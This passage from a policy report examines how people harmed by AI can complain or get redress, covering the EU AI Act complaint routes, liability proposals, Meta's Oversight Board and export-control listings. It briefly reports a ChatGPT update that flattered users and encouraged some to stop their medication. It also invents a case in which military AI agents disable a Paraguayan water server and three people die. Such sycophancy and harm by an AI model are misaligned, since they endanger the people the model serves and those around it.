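| What happens next | A reference number, notice if the complaint is outside the Office's remit, and possible referral to another authority | A reference number, and notice if the complaint is ineligible | Updates and follow-up questions through a secure inbox |

Losing anonymity could deter companies from using the downstream channel, since they would be accusing a supplier they depend on. PPC Land reports that the Commission keeps these complaint files for ten years after closing them, and that the accused company can see the file when it defends itself. Insiders are better protected because, since August 2026, the EU's rules against retaliation have also covered people who report breaches of the AI Act.

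Developers of the most advanced models must test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, but the Commission does not accept complaints about these duties through the general tool. Business customers and insiders can report a developer that skipped its safety tests, while a person harmed as a result has to base a complaint on another rule the developer broke. The restriction may exist because outsiders seldom know how a company tested its model, but their accounts of harm could still help the AI Office decide what to investigate.

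### What the AI Office must do with a complaint

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the AI Office can now demand documents, inspect premises and order companies to comply in relation to the systems it supervises. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover for most breaches, and up to €35 million or 7% for using a banned practice, whichever is higher in each case. A company that refuses to cooperate faces further daily penalties.

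No OECD contact point has powers like these, but complainants cannot control whether the AI Office uses them. Under Article 85, authorities must take complaints "into account" in their supervision and handle them under their own procedures. The Act sets no deadline for a reply, does not require the AI Office to investigate or to explain why it has not, and gives complainants no right of appeal. If the Office investigates, it can close the case by accepting binding promises from the company without asking the complainant. Any fine goes into the EU budget.

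The Act gives national authorities and accused companies more procedural rights than it gives complainants. When a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a company, the Office must say within four months whether it will act and, if not, why. An accused company can read the file and respond to preliminary findings before the Office rules against it. The Act gives complainants a place in the proceedings only when the accused is an EU institution. In those cases the EU's data protection supervisor, who can fine the institution, must ensure that complainants are "associated closely with the proceedings".

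There is a case for treating complaints mainly as information. The Act is largely a product safety law, and other EU and national laws, as its preamble notes, already offer remedies to people whose rights AI has harmed. A regulator that had to rule on every complaint might also neglect more serious problems that nobody had complained about. But EU competition law gives complainants rights without requiring the Commission to pursue every complaint about a cartel. A complainant with a legitimate interest can get a reasoned rejection and challenge it in court. Privacy law also gives complainants more than the AI Act does, since they can go to court if a data protection authority does not tell them within three months how their complaint is progressing.

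No complaints under Article 85 or Article 89(2) are publicly known so far. This is weak evidence of low demand, because the AI Office handles complaints confidentially and most of the Act became enforceable only recently. According to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, enforcement began on August 2, 2026 for banned practices, the rules on general-purpose models, and the duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI or looking at a deepfake. The main rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, do not apply until December 2, 2027.

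National authorities, due to be in place by August 2025, are also behind schedule. When Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* appeared the following summer, only eight of the 27 member states were on the Commission's list of national contact points, three of them provisionally. In a country without an authority, a person may have nowhere to send a complaint about a system outside the AI Office's remit.

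### The right to an explanation

Article 86 lets people seek an explanation directly from an organisation that used a high-risk AI system to make a decision about them. For example, if a bank in Spain refuses a man a loan after an AI system rates his creditworthiness, he can ask the bank to explain clearly the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, if the person believes they have harmed his health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must be on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring, education, credit, public benefits, policing and asylum. The list also includes systems that help run critical infrastructure, but the right does not cover them.

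An explanation does not reverse the decision, but it may show the man what to challenge. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. In February 2025 the European Court of Justice held that EU privacy law already entitles people to an explanation of automated credit scoring, so Article 86 probably matters most when an employee makes the decision using a system's output.

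It is unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, left the Act's general start date at August 2, 2026 and postponed only three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it appears to apply already. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk was postponed. The bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. The man could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list, and that lawmakers could easily have postponed the article too.

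Article 111 may cause him more trouble. Under it, the Act applies to companies using a high-risk system that was on the market before December 2, 2027 only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this exempts the bank from Article 86 for as long as it keeps its current system. The amending law's preamble extends the exemption to later copies of the same model. Public authorities must make their systems comply by August 2030, but private companies have no such deadline. A court might read the exemption more narrowly, since explaining a decision does not require redesigning the system. Until one does, people cannot count on getting explanations of decisions made with older systems.

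### A complaint from Kenya

The Act primarily protects people in Europe, so a person harmed elsewhere is a harder case. Suppose Achieng, a teacher in Kisumu, discovers that a former pupil has used an image generator to make realistic nude pictures of her and sent them to her school. She becomes ill and loses her job. An American company developed the image generator and its underlying model, and sells the generator in Kenya and the EU.

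Achieng can allege a breach of the Act. Since December 2, 2026, it has banned companies from putting on the EU market a system meant to produce such pictures without the subject's consent. The ban also covers a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them if the company has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. Her complaint would be against the company, because the Act does not regulate her former pupil's private use of the product.

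Achieng has a good argument from the Act's text that she can complain. Article 85 is open to "any natural or legal person" with grounds to suspect a breach, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a law firm's guide, indicates that complainants do not need a specific interest in the case. The Act's opening provisions state that it applies to affected persons "located in the Union", but the term "affected person" appears in Article 86, on the right to an explanation, and not in Article 85. The natural reading is that Achieng can complain but has no right to an explanation. Complainants using the general tool are asked for the country where the incident occurred, and the Commission does not say in its description of the tool whether that country has to be in the EU.

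Achieng could avoid the problem by asking a European campaign group to complain in its own name. *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, from Latvia's central bank, lists public interest organisations among those who can use the tool. Going through a group would also let her keep her name off the complaint, provided the group could describe the breach without identifying her.

Where the company sells the product matters more than where Achieng lives. The Act covers foreign developers that supply their systems in the EU or whose systems produce output that is used there. If the company sold the image generator only in Africa, and nobody used its pictures in Europe, it would not have breached the Act. The same would generally be true of a European company that built a system purely for export. If the European version had good safeguards and the Kenyan version had none, the company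 would probably have complied with the Act even though Achieng was harmed.

If the European version has the same flaw, the AI Office is the competent authority, because one company developed both the model and the image generator. If a different company had built the generator on the American firm's model, the complaint would normally go to a national authority in the EU, unless the generator was part of a very large online platform. National authorities also handle complaints about a few kinds of system even when the same company developed the system and its model, including systems that banks or police forces provide.

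At best, Achieng's complaint could lead the AI Office to investigate, fine the company and order it to fix the product, but the company could comply by adding safeguards only for users in Europe. If the Office ruled against the company, it would have to publish the decision, which she could use as evidence elsewhere, as the fishermen at Tata Mundra used the findings of the IFC's watchdog. She would receive no money and might never hear what the Office decided. If the Office ignored her, she would have no right to complain to the European Ombudsman, because the EU treaties give that right only to EU citizens and residents. She could separately ask an OECD contact point to mediate between her and the company, citing the OECD's guidance on responsible AI.

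### Compensation

In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people sue over harm from AI by making fault easier to prove under national law. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some circumstances they could have presumed that a company's failure to meet its duties had caused the system's harmful output. This would have helped, for example, a job applicant whom recruitment software had rejected because of her ethnicity. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

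The remaining option is the revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for harm from a defect even if they were not careless. Claimants can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses to comply, or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. A decision by the AI Office could therefore help an injured person win compensation in a later lawsuit, even though the Office cannot award any itself.

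The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of personal data files. It does not cover discrimination, a refused loan or a lost job that did not result from an injury, which are among the harms people are most likely to suffer from automated decisions. Claimants must rely instead on privacy law, discrimination law and national rules on fault, and may have to prove how a system they cannot inspect reached its output. Consumer groups can bring some cases for them, because the AI Act is now on the list of laws that these groups can enforce through collective lawsuits.

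Achieng's illness could count as psychological harm, but the directive would probably not help her. Under EU rules on product liability, a court normally applies the law of the country where the injured person lives if the product was on sale there, which for her means Kenyan law. She would also have to find a European court willing to hear a claim against an American company over harm in Kenya.

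Achieng's own courts may be a better option. In April 2025 Kenya's High Court held that it could hear a claim against Meta over posts that Facebook's algorithm had allegedly promoted during the war in Ethiopia. The court did not decide whether Meta was liable. Even if Achieng won, she might have to collect the money abroad, as the villagers in Ecuador tried to do with their judgment against Chevron.

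## Proposed complaint and appeal channels for frontier AI

The EU's complaint tool would let Achieng, the invented teacher in Kisumu, report the company behind the image generator, but it would not get her a remedy. Researchers, campaigners and lawyers have proposed other channels for people harmed by frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. Most of these proposals are designed for a product's users, and Achieng never used the image generator. The developer's logs, which record what users asked for and what the system produced, might show that her former pupil made the pictures, but she has no access to the logs. The table shows how each channel would handle her case.

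| Channel | Could Achieng file? | Who pays? | Who sees the logs? | Is the outcome binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own forms | For some problems | Developer | Developer | No outside decision |
| Public reporting scheme | If the organiser accepts non-users | Developer, customer, government or charity | Developer, unless reporters attach transcripts | No |
| Public AI ombudsman | If the law admits foreigners | Taxpayers or industry | Ombudsman, if the law allows | Depends on the law |
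| Board like Meta's | If its rules admit non-users | Developer, through a trust | Board, as far as the developer agrees | In individual cases |
| Strict liability | Only after a catastrophe | Developer, if it loses | Court and both sides | Yes |
| Certification with a liability shield | No | Probably developers | Private certifier | Certifier can withdraw the shield |

### What developers offer now

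OpenAI and Anthropic let users appeal if they lose their accounts. Each company's own staff decide the appeals, and no outside appeals body can overrule them. Anthropic publishes how many appeals it receives and grants, so outsiders can work out the success rate but not whether the decisions were right.

Non-users can report harmful content, but they have few ways to insist on an answer. Italy's data protection authority secured one exception. In 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and before lifting the order it required the company to give non-users as well as users a way to request the correction or deletion of their personal data. People can use this channel if ChatGPT's output falsely describes them as criminals, but it doesn't help a teacher whose former pupil has used AI to make pictures of her.

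Some developers also have bodies that oversee management, but they do not hear complaints from the public. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee does not publish its decisions, according to an article in Just Security. Appointees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust hold a majority on the company's board. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, call the trust innovative but object that its governing agreement is secret, its trustees serve for only a year, and shareholders can override it.

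### Counting reports to find a pattern

In late April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update about a week after releasing it. Users had complained online that the chatbot endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, suggest that the complaints worked partly because the chatbot's flattery made good social media material. A fault that harms only a small group may never attract such attention. Around the same time, people described on Reddit how ChatGPT had fed severe delusions, but OpenAI had made no comparable response when the researchers wrote that June. OpenAI announced parental controls in September, a week after the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued the company.

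Dai and colleagues propose a permanent reporting scheme for each AI system. People affected by the system report their experiences, an administrator analyses the reports together as they arrive, and certain patterns trigger action. The administrator can be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider such as a regulator or campaign group. For example, a hospital might collect reports about software that writes up doctors' notes, find that it repeatedly makes mistakes about pregnancy complications, and warn its maternity staff. The administrator can also choose to accept reports from non-users, such as patients or users' relatives.

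Deciding whether a pattern in complaints is real takes some statistics. Suppose women over 60 make up 10% of a bank's loan applicants but file 25% of the complaints that its algorithm unfairly refused a loan. They may just be more likely to complain. If the administrator assumes they are at most twice as likely as others to report the same treatment, they would file at most about 18% of the complaints if the algorithm treated everyone alike (0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9)). A share of 25% then suggests unequal treatment, provided there are enough complaints to rule out chance.

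The administrator will want to repeat this check as reports come in, but repeating an ordinary test raises the chance of a false alarm. An earlier method by some of the same researchers therefore uses a sequential test, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to, say, 5%. The result still depends on the assumption about who reports, which the reports alone cannot confirm.

Analysing reports together can reveal who is most at risk. Doctors noticed heart inflammation in some patients after Covid vaccination, and analysis of VAERS, the American database of reported side effects, later helped show that the extra risk was concentrated in younger men. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, by contrast, passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must answer it. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action that resulted from those complaints taken together. A vaccine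 report brings the patient no remedy, and the AI scheme would be closer to that model, so Achieng's report might protect other women without helping her.

It would also depend on somebody acting on the results. A developer that runs its own scheme can fix the system quickly, but it can also hide what it learns. An outsider can use publicity or a lawsuit but cannot change the system, and often runs short of money. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, collected reports of recommended YouTube videos that people regretted watching and found that non-English speakers fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its algorithm. Statistics from Fairfare, which pools pay data from ride-hailing drivers, did help bring about legislation.

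### From a report to a remedy

A person who wants a remedy must first discover that an AI system was involved. Pittsburgh used a crime-prediction algorithm for more than a year before the public found out. In the United States, a job applicant uncovered age discrimination by the tutoring company iTutorGroup only by reapplying with a later date of birth and getting an interview. The company's software had rejected more than 200 qualified people.

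The next difficulty is getting evidence. Teachers in Houston could not check the scores that put their jobs at risk because the software company treated its formula as a trade secret. In 2017 a federal judge let their claim go ahead for that reason, and the school district settled.

Even a body with binding powers may not be able to control a foreign developer. In 2020 Finnish police used face-recognition software from the American company Clearview AI to look for victims of child sexual abuse. Finland's data protection ombudsman later ordered the police to inform the people they could identify and to ask Clearview to delete the images. Regulators in France, Italy and the Netherlands fined Clearview directly, but the company denied that European law applied to it.

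A public AI ombudsman could help complainants by identifying the system, finding the right regulator and demanding the evidence. Masaar's *Redress and Remedy*, a campaign page by an Egyptian group that works on technology and law, calls for one, as well as ombudsman offices inside companies and group claims for widespread harm. Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) asked for a channel through which users could report serious risks to a model's developer, who would have to fix them where possible or alert the regulator. The institute, a British research body, also recommended an AI ombudsman for Britain that year. MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026) reports that the Open Rights Group, a British privacy campaign, called for a public watchdog that could demand audits and block the use of AI systems.

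A taxpayer-funded ombudsman would probably serve people in its own country first. A Kenyan ombudsman could advise Achieng but would struggle to make an American developer hand over its logs. A US ombudsman would have a better chance of getting them, if it accepted complaints from abroad as OECD contact points do.

*How to Design a Better AI Regulator* (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) discusses a different design, which the White House was reportedly reviewing in August 2026. It is modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that regulates American stockbrokers and makes them accept binding arbitration when a customer demands it. An AI regulator with the same rule would give customers real power over developers, but it would not help Achieng, who is not a customer.

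### Meta's Oversight Board

The best-known outside appeals body in the technology industry is the Oversight Board, which Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, set up and funds. The Board started work in 2020 and has 20 members from around the world (Oversight Board, 2026). Users who disagree with Meta's decision to remove a post or leave it up can appeal to the Board, which selects a small number of cases to review. Meta must carry out the Board's rulings on individual posts. The Board also recommends changes to Meta's rules, and Meta must respond publicly to these recommendations but does not have to adopt them.

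In a 2024 case resembling Achieng's, an Instagram account posted an AI-generated nude picture of an Indian public figure. A user reported it twice, and Meta closed both reports without reviewing them. The user then appealed to the Board, and Meta removed the picture once the Board took up the case. The complainant did not have to be the woman in the picture, but did need an account. Someone without one would have to ask a user to complain for them.

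In a typical year users have sent the Oversight Board hundreds of thousands of appeals, but Yoshino and Lemos report just over 200 decisions since it began. For most users, the Board therefore matters mainly through its recommendations. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) records that after one recommendation, Meta effectively ended a blanket ban on calling certain people "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr". Turner (2026) reports in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that after another, Meta began telling more users when it had removed their posts at a government's request.

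By the Board's count, Meta has adopted about 75% of its more than 300 recommendations in whole or in part. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* gives 80% of 326, but this includes recommendations that Meta has promised only to explore. Neither figure shows how much the recommendations mattered, and a company can more easily accept many small changes than one that costs it money.

Meta made its largest recent changes without the Board. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, dropped hate speech rules that had protected immigrants and LGBTQ users, and stopped proactively looking for many kinds of violation, as Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies* describes. That April the Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and publishing no assessment of their effect on human rights. The Board could still overrule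 Meta on a particular post, but it had to apply the new rules alongside human rights standards and could not restore the old ones.

Meta also has influence over the Board through funding. It cannot punish the Board for a ruling by taking back money it has already paid into the Board's trust, but it can decline to give more. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reports that Meta cut the Board's funding sharply and told members it might stop funding the Board after 2028. In May 2026, the Board's co-chair, Paolo Carozza, announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding* that Meta had committed enough money for the Board to operate through 2028. Meta had not yet transferred all of it, according to Quartz (2026).

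### An Oversight Board for AI developers

Members of the Oversight Board have spent much of 2026 recommending their oversight model to AI companies. In July the Board published an assessment of leading AI models, which Bell (2026) reported in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*. In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) drew on experience as a Board member to discuss what AI oversight would require. On October 1 the Board published an open letter to developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

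Yoshino and Lemos, who are also members, propose the most specific design. They want each body to have irrevocable funding, members from around the world whom the company can remove only for cause, and standards that the company cannot change for its own convenience. Each body would publish reasons for its decisions, and some decisions would bind the company. These protections would make its members more secure than the UN sanctions Ombudsperson, who works on short contracts.

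The Board has an interest in this campaign because it may need new funders after 2028. But its members know firsthand how a company treats an outside reviewer, and Yoshino and Lemos admit that the Board is far from perfect. No leading AI developer is publicly known to have accepted such a body.

An appeals board like Meta's Oversight Board would suit some AI complaints better than others. It could easily order a developer to restore an account. Harm from a chatbot's answer would be harder to remedy, because the answer is private and has usually had its effect before anyone complains, whereas a social media post stays online until somebody removes it. The cause of a harmful answer often lies in how the developer trained the chatbot, and if the new board had the same powers as Meta's, it could only make recommendations about training.

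To investigate a complaint from a non-user such as Achieng, the board would have to look at another person's private requests to the image generator. It would need both a right to inspect the logs of those requests and rules on when it could do so. For a model that people download and run on their own computers, the developer may have no logs to inspect.

### Who pays when a user causes the harm

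An appeals board of this kind would not normally award damages, so people who want compensation would still have to go to court. One American proposal would expand what they could claim there, and another would narrow it.

Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) presents a model bill that would make developers strictly liable, meaning that victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. The institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that such proof is impossible when only the developer knows how it trained and tested the model. The bill would cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and only if the harm reached one of these levels in a single event or over 12 months:

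- at least 100 deaths
- at least 500 serious injuries
- at least US$1 billion in property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

Victims could sue individually or as a group, and developers could not use contracts to force them into arbitration or make them waive their claims. Developers that release a model for anyone to download would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

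Achieng's case alone would fall far below these thresholds. Hundreds of similar cases in a year might reach the threshold of 500 serious injuries, if courts counted psychological harm and treated the image generator as part of a general-purpose model. She would also have to persuade an American court to hear a claim about harm in Kenya, and the Indian fishermen who sued the IFC failed at a similar step. After a catastrophe, damages could exceed the developer's assets, so victims who won in court might still collect little.

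In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes shielding some developers from lawsuits. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards, and developers could volunteer for annual audits by one of these bodies. Certified developers could not be sued under tort law (the law on compensation for injury) over harm caused by users' misuse. The shield would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developers, or harm from a developer's own use of its model. To discourage lax auditing, the commission could cancel a private body's licence, which would remove the shield from every developer that body had certified.

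Ball mainly argues that AI will become a foundation for most other activity, like electricity or the telephone. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and a developer that had to pay for every misuse of its AI might stop developing it. Ball adds that juries without technical knowledge would write the safety rules one case at a time.

The comparison with telephones is only partly convincing. A phone company does not normally listen to calls, while an AI developer can train its model to refuse certain requests and can often monitor how people use it. The developer of Achieng's image generator could have blocked sexual pictures of real people. Making it pay for failing to take such a precaution would not mean making it pay for everything its users do.

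Ball also points out that lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate people. Only about half of the money awarded in American tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal programme for vaccine injuries. But that programme pays injured people from a fund in return for limiting their right to sue manufacturers, whereas Ball's plan would limit the right to sue without creating a fund. Under the plan, Achieng would need to show gross negligence or worse to bring a tort claim against a certified developer, though she could still sue her former pupil or rely on other laws.

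A legislature could adopt both proposals, because Ball would accept a shield limited to smaller harms, such as those below US$500 million. Developers would then be strictly liable for catastrophes and largely protected from claims over ordinary misuse, including Achieng's claim.

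## Could a complaint mechanism restrain a dominant AI power?

Nobody has built a complaint mechanism for people harmed by a dominant AI power. The best guide to whether one could work is how other powerful institutions have treated outsiders who complained.

| Mechanism | Who controls its mandate | Standard | Who holds the evidence | Does the outcome bind? | Outside pressure behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
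| World Bank Panel and IFC watchdog | The institutions' own boards | The institutions' own policies | The institutions, which open their files | No | US Congress for the Panel, campaigners for both |
| OECD contact points | Member governments | OECD Guidelines | Company | No | Mostly publicity |
| UN sanctions Ombudsperson | Security Council | Reasonable and credible basis for the listing | Governments | Yes, unless governments override it | European courts |
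| UN claims process in Haiti | UN | Private law claims, as the UN defines them | UN | Nobody heard the claims | Press and UN experts |
| Investor-state arbitration | Governments, by treaty | Investment treaty | Both sides | Yes | Competition for foreign capital |
| Bangladesh Accord arbitration | Brands and unions | The Accord | Both sides | Yes | Shoppers, after Rana Plaza |
| US Data Protection Review Court | US president | American surveillance rules | Intelligence agencies | Yes | European courts and trade in data |
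| Porgera programme | Barrick | Barrick's eligibility rules | Claimants and Barrick | On women who signed | Campaigners and lawyers |
| EU AI Act complaints | EU lawmakers | AI Act | Developer, but the regulator can demand it | Only if the regulator acts | Access to the EU market |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta and the Board's trust | Meta's rules and human rights | Meta | On individual posts | Public criticism |

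### When institutions gave way

Most of the binding mechanisms exist because someone could deny the institution something it needed. European judges could unfreeze accounts that the Security Council wanted frozen and cut American companies off from European data. Investors could build elsewhere, and shoppers could stop buying a brand's clothes. The victims seldom had this power. Haiti's cholera victims and the villagers in Ecuador found nobody with this power who would use it for them.

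Meta accepted binding rulings under weaker pressure, but it gives up almost nothing by following a ruling on one post. Small remedies helped complainants elsewhere too, since the Security Council can take one man off a sanctions list, and an American agency can delete one journalist's emails, without changing any policy. Investor-state arbitration is the only mechanism in the table that regularly makes governments pay large sums, and its users are foreign investors, whose money those governments want.

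Timing also mattered. The fashion brands and many governments agreed to arbitration before they knew which cases they would lose, when refusing would have hurt them. The IFC's board, by contrast, kept the power to decide what its policy covered and used it after reading the findings. It also helps if a complainant wins when officials do nothing, as happens after the Ombudsperson recommends a delisting.

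These patterns come from about a dozen cases, most of them well known because they produced results. The table omits institutions that resisted similar pressure and set up no complaint mechanism, so it probably makes pressure look more effective than it is.

The United States applied much of the pressure on the development banks, as Park argues. No other state can put the same pressure on the United States, so how it treats foreigners who object to its technology controls is the closest existing test of how a dominant AI power might behave.

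### Getting off the Entity List

The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and people who generally cannot receive American goods, software or technology without a licence from the Commerce Department. The licence requirement also covers many products that are sold by foreigners but subject to American export rules. An AI company on the list can lose access to the best chips.

A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides who is on the Entity List. It adds names by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) explains. Any one department can therefore keep a company on the list. The UN sanctions committee had a similar rule for removals until 2011.

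A listed company can ask the committee's chair in writing to be removed. The members are supposed to vote within 30 days of the chair circulating the request, but they can postpone the vote, according to *BIS Meets Loper Bright* (Moloney, 2025), an article on the list's legal basis. Hefei Bitland, a Chinese technology company, spent four years on the list, and three other firms spent about three. Moloney counts from the day of listing, so some of that time may have passed before the companies asked to be removed. A department that loses the vote can appeal, ultimately to the president, but the company has no appeal within the agency.

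Commerce does not appear to publish a success rate for Entity List removal requests. PolicyRisk's *Commerce Seeks Input on Entity List Removal Requests* (2026) reports that Commerce expects about 20 requests, each taking 15 hours to prepare. Those 20 include requests about a second, milder list. By comparison, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* counts 142 additions to the Entity List in 2025. Few listed companies seem to think a petition is worth the effort.

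Those that do get off the list usually have something to offer. The Chinese telecoms company ZTE came off after pleading guilty and agreeing to pay more than US$1 billion, according to The Wire China. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it removed another group because the United States wanted to cooperate with India on nuclear energy. Arrow, an American distributor of computer chips, succeeded fastest. The Commerce Department listed its Chinese trading company in October 2025 and had lifted the restrictions by October 20, according to DIGITIMES. Arrow had explained how its local companies were related and promised to tighten its export checks.

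A company needs to know the facts behind its listing before it can contest them. Commerce listed the Chinese chipmaker YMTC in December 2022, and the company's lawyers requested the proposal behind the decision under freedom of information law. They were still seeking it in October 2025, nearly three years after the listing, when a federal judge ruled that Commerce had not properly justified withholding it, as WorldECR (2025) reports.

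A listed company's suppliers can also apply for licences to sell to it, but officials can close this route without changing any rule. The annual report counts more than 2,100 such licences under the Biden administration, mostly for sales to the chipmaker SMIC and the technology company Huawei, and only 16 new ones in the last nine months of 2025.

### Relief through Beijing

Chinese companies have recently gained more from their government's bargaining than from petitions. In September 2025 Commerce extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. Koren and Spicher estimate that this covered 20,000 more companies in China alone (*Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, 2026). China retaliated, the two presidents met, and Commerce suspended the rule for a year. The department has since extended the suspension to January 10, 2027 (Bureau of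 Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2026).

The AI developer DeepSeek benefited in a similar way. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a panel of American officials approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, along with the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The firms did not have to show that they were harmless. A company from a country with less bargaining power could not count on the same treatment.

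### Xiaomi and WuXi in court

American judges will examine the reasons for a listing on some lists but not others. The Administrative Procedure Act lets people challenge a federal agency's decision as arbitrary or unsupported by evidence, but Congress exempted the Entity List from it. Changji Esquel, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, sued after the Commerce Department listed it in 2020 for using forced labour, which the company denied. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), a federal appeals court held that the company had to show a breach of a "clear and mandatory" limit in the statute. The judges repeated an earlier description of such claims as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate last throw in American football, and held that the company probably could not show such a breach.

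The Pentagon keeps a separate list of Chinese military companies, and judges can review it under the ordinary rules. In January 2021 it added the smartphone maker Xiaomi, which would soon have barred Americans from owning the company's shares. The Pentagon gave no reasons until Xiaomi sued two weeks later. The government then produced a two-page memo that relied on two facts, Xiaomi's investment in 5G networks and artificial intelligence and a state award naming its founder an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics".

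The judge in *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021) found the government's reasons weak, even though courts give it extra deference on national security. The memo misquoted the statute. More than 500 entrepreneurs had received the award, including the maker of a well-known chili sauce. The judge added that if investing in AI were enough, the Pentagon could list almost any Chinese technology company. He blocked the listing on March 12, and in May the Pentagon agreed to remove Xiaomi. The company's shares had lost about US$10 billion in value by mid-February, and Xiaomi could not recover its losses because of the government's immunity.

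The drug services company WuXi AppTec repeated this success in 2026. The Pentagon listed it on June 8, and a judge blocked the listing on August 7. According to Bureaucracy Times' *The Pentagon Mistook a Fund's Portfolio for a Company's Owner* (2026), officials mistook the percentage of a state-linked fund's money invested in WuXi for the percentage of WuXi that the fund owned. Customers cancelled or paused work within weeks of the listing. The Pentagon removed WuXi in November but reserved the right to list it again on other grounds.

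In these cases, American courts held the government's most powerful department to its own rules, and it obeyed. But the judges examined the Pentagon's reasons without overturning its policy. AFP's *WuXi AppTec sues Pentagon over blacklisting* notes that the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu, both major AI developers, to the same list. They may find it harder to win because the Pentagon gave an additional reason for listing each company, which is that it contributes to China's merging of civilian and military technology. Three shareholders sued alongside Xiaomi, but the judge based his order on the harm to the company and did not rule on the harm to them, so it is unclear how far a listed company's foreign customers would get in court.

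### A hospital loses its model

The three complaints that follow are invented. Suppose that one country leads the world in AI by several years, that hospitals and companies everywhere rely on its models, and that its government decides who may use them.

A hospital in Jordan that uses the leading model to read scans and check drug doses could suddenly lose the service. The dominant power's government might cut off the data centre that connects the hospital to the model because it suspects another customer there of using banned computing power. The United States is already moving in this direction. A rule it issued in November 2026 covers some foreign data centres that give remote access to computing power, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

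If the hegemon's law resembled the rules for the Entity List, officials would need "specific and articulable facts" against anyone they listed. The hospital could reply that their facts concern another customer. But if officials had restricted the data centre or the whole country, they might not need any facts about the hospital. The hospital can prove what happened to its patients, but the government holds the file on the other customer. The officials who ordered the cut-off would probably also hear the complaint.

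The hospital has no leverage. The developer has some, since it wants other hospitals to trust its service, and Jordan's government has some if the hegemon needs its cooperation. This is still the most promising of the three complaints, because the hegemon would give up very little by restoring one hospital's access. The mechanism would have to be fast, though, because some patients could not wait the two months that Xiaomi waited for its injunction. A useful rule would restore medical services within a day and let officials argue afterwards for cutting them off.

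### A town without water

AI agents working for the dominant power's military search foreign networks for hackers and disable a server in Paraguay. The server also controls a town's water treatment, and three people die before engineers repair it.

A legal standard is fairly easy to find, but evidence is harder to get. Most legal systems require people to take care not to poison their neighbours, and under international law a state is responsible for what its armed forces do. But the town has only a broken server and some sick residents to show, and it may never learn whose agents were involved. The hegemon has the logs that record what the agents did and who instructed them.

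Paraguay's courts would probably have to dismiss a claim against a foreign military because of immunity. The dominant power's courts might dismiss it because the injury happened abroad, as American courts did with the Tata Mundra fishermen's claim, or because the evidence is secret. Paraguay's government could take up the claim through diplomatic protection if it were willing to risk a quarrel.

A claims commission would serve the town better if the two governments had set it up in advance, required the hegemon to preserve its logs and let a neutral investigator read them. The UN promised a claims commission in Haiti but never created one. Paraguay could insist on a commission if it had something the hegemon wanted, such as cheap hydroelectric power for data centres. Compensation for three deaths would cost the hegemon almost nothing, but it might fight the claim to avoid revealing where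 its agents operate.

### A country priced out

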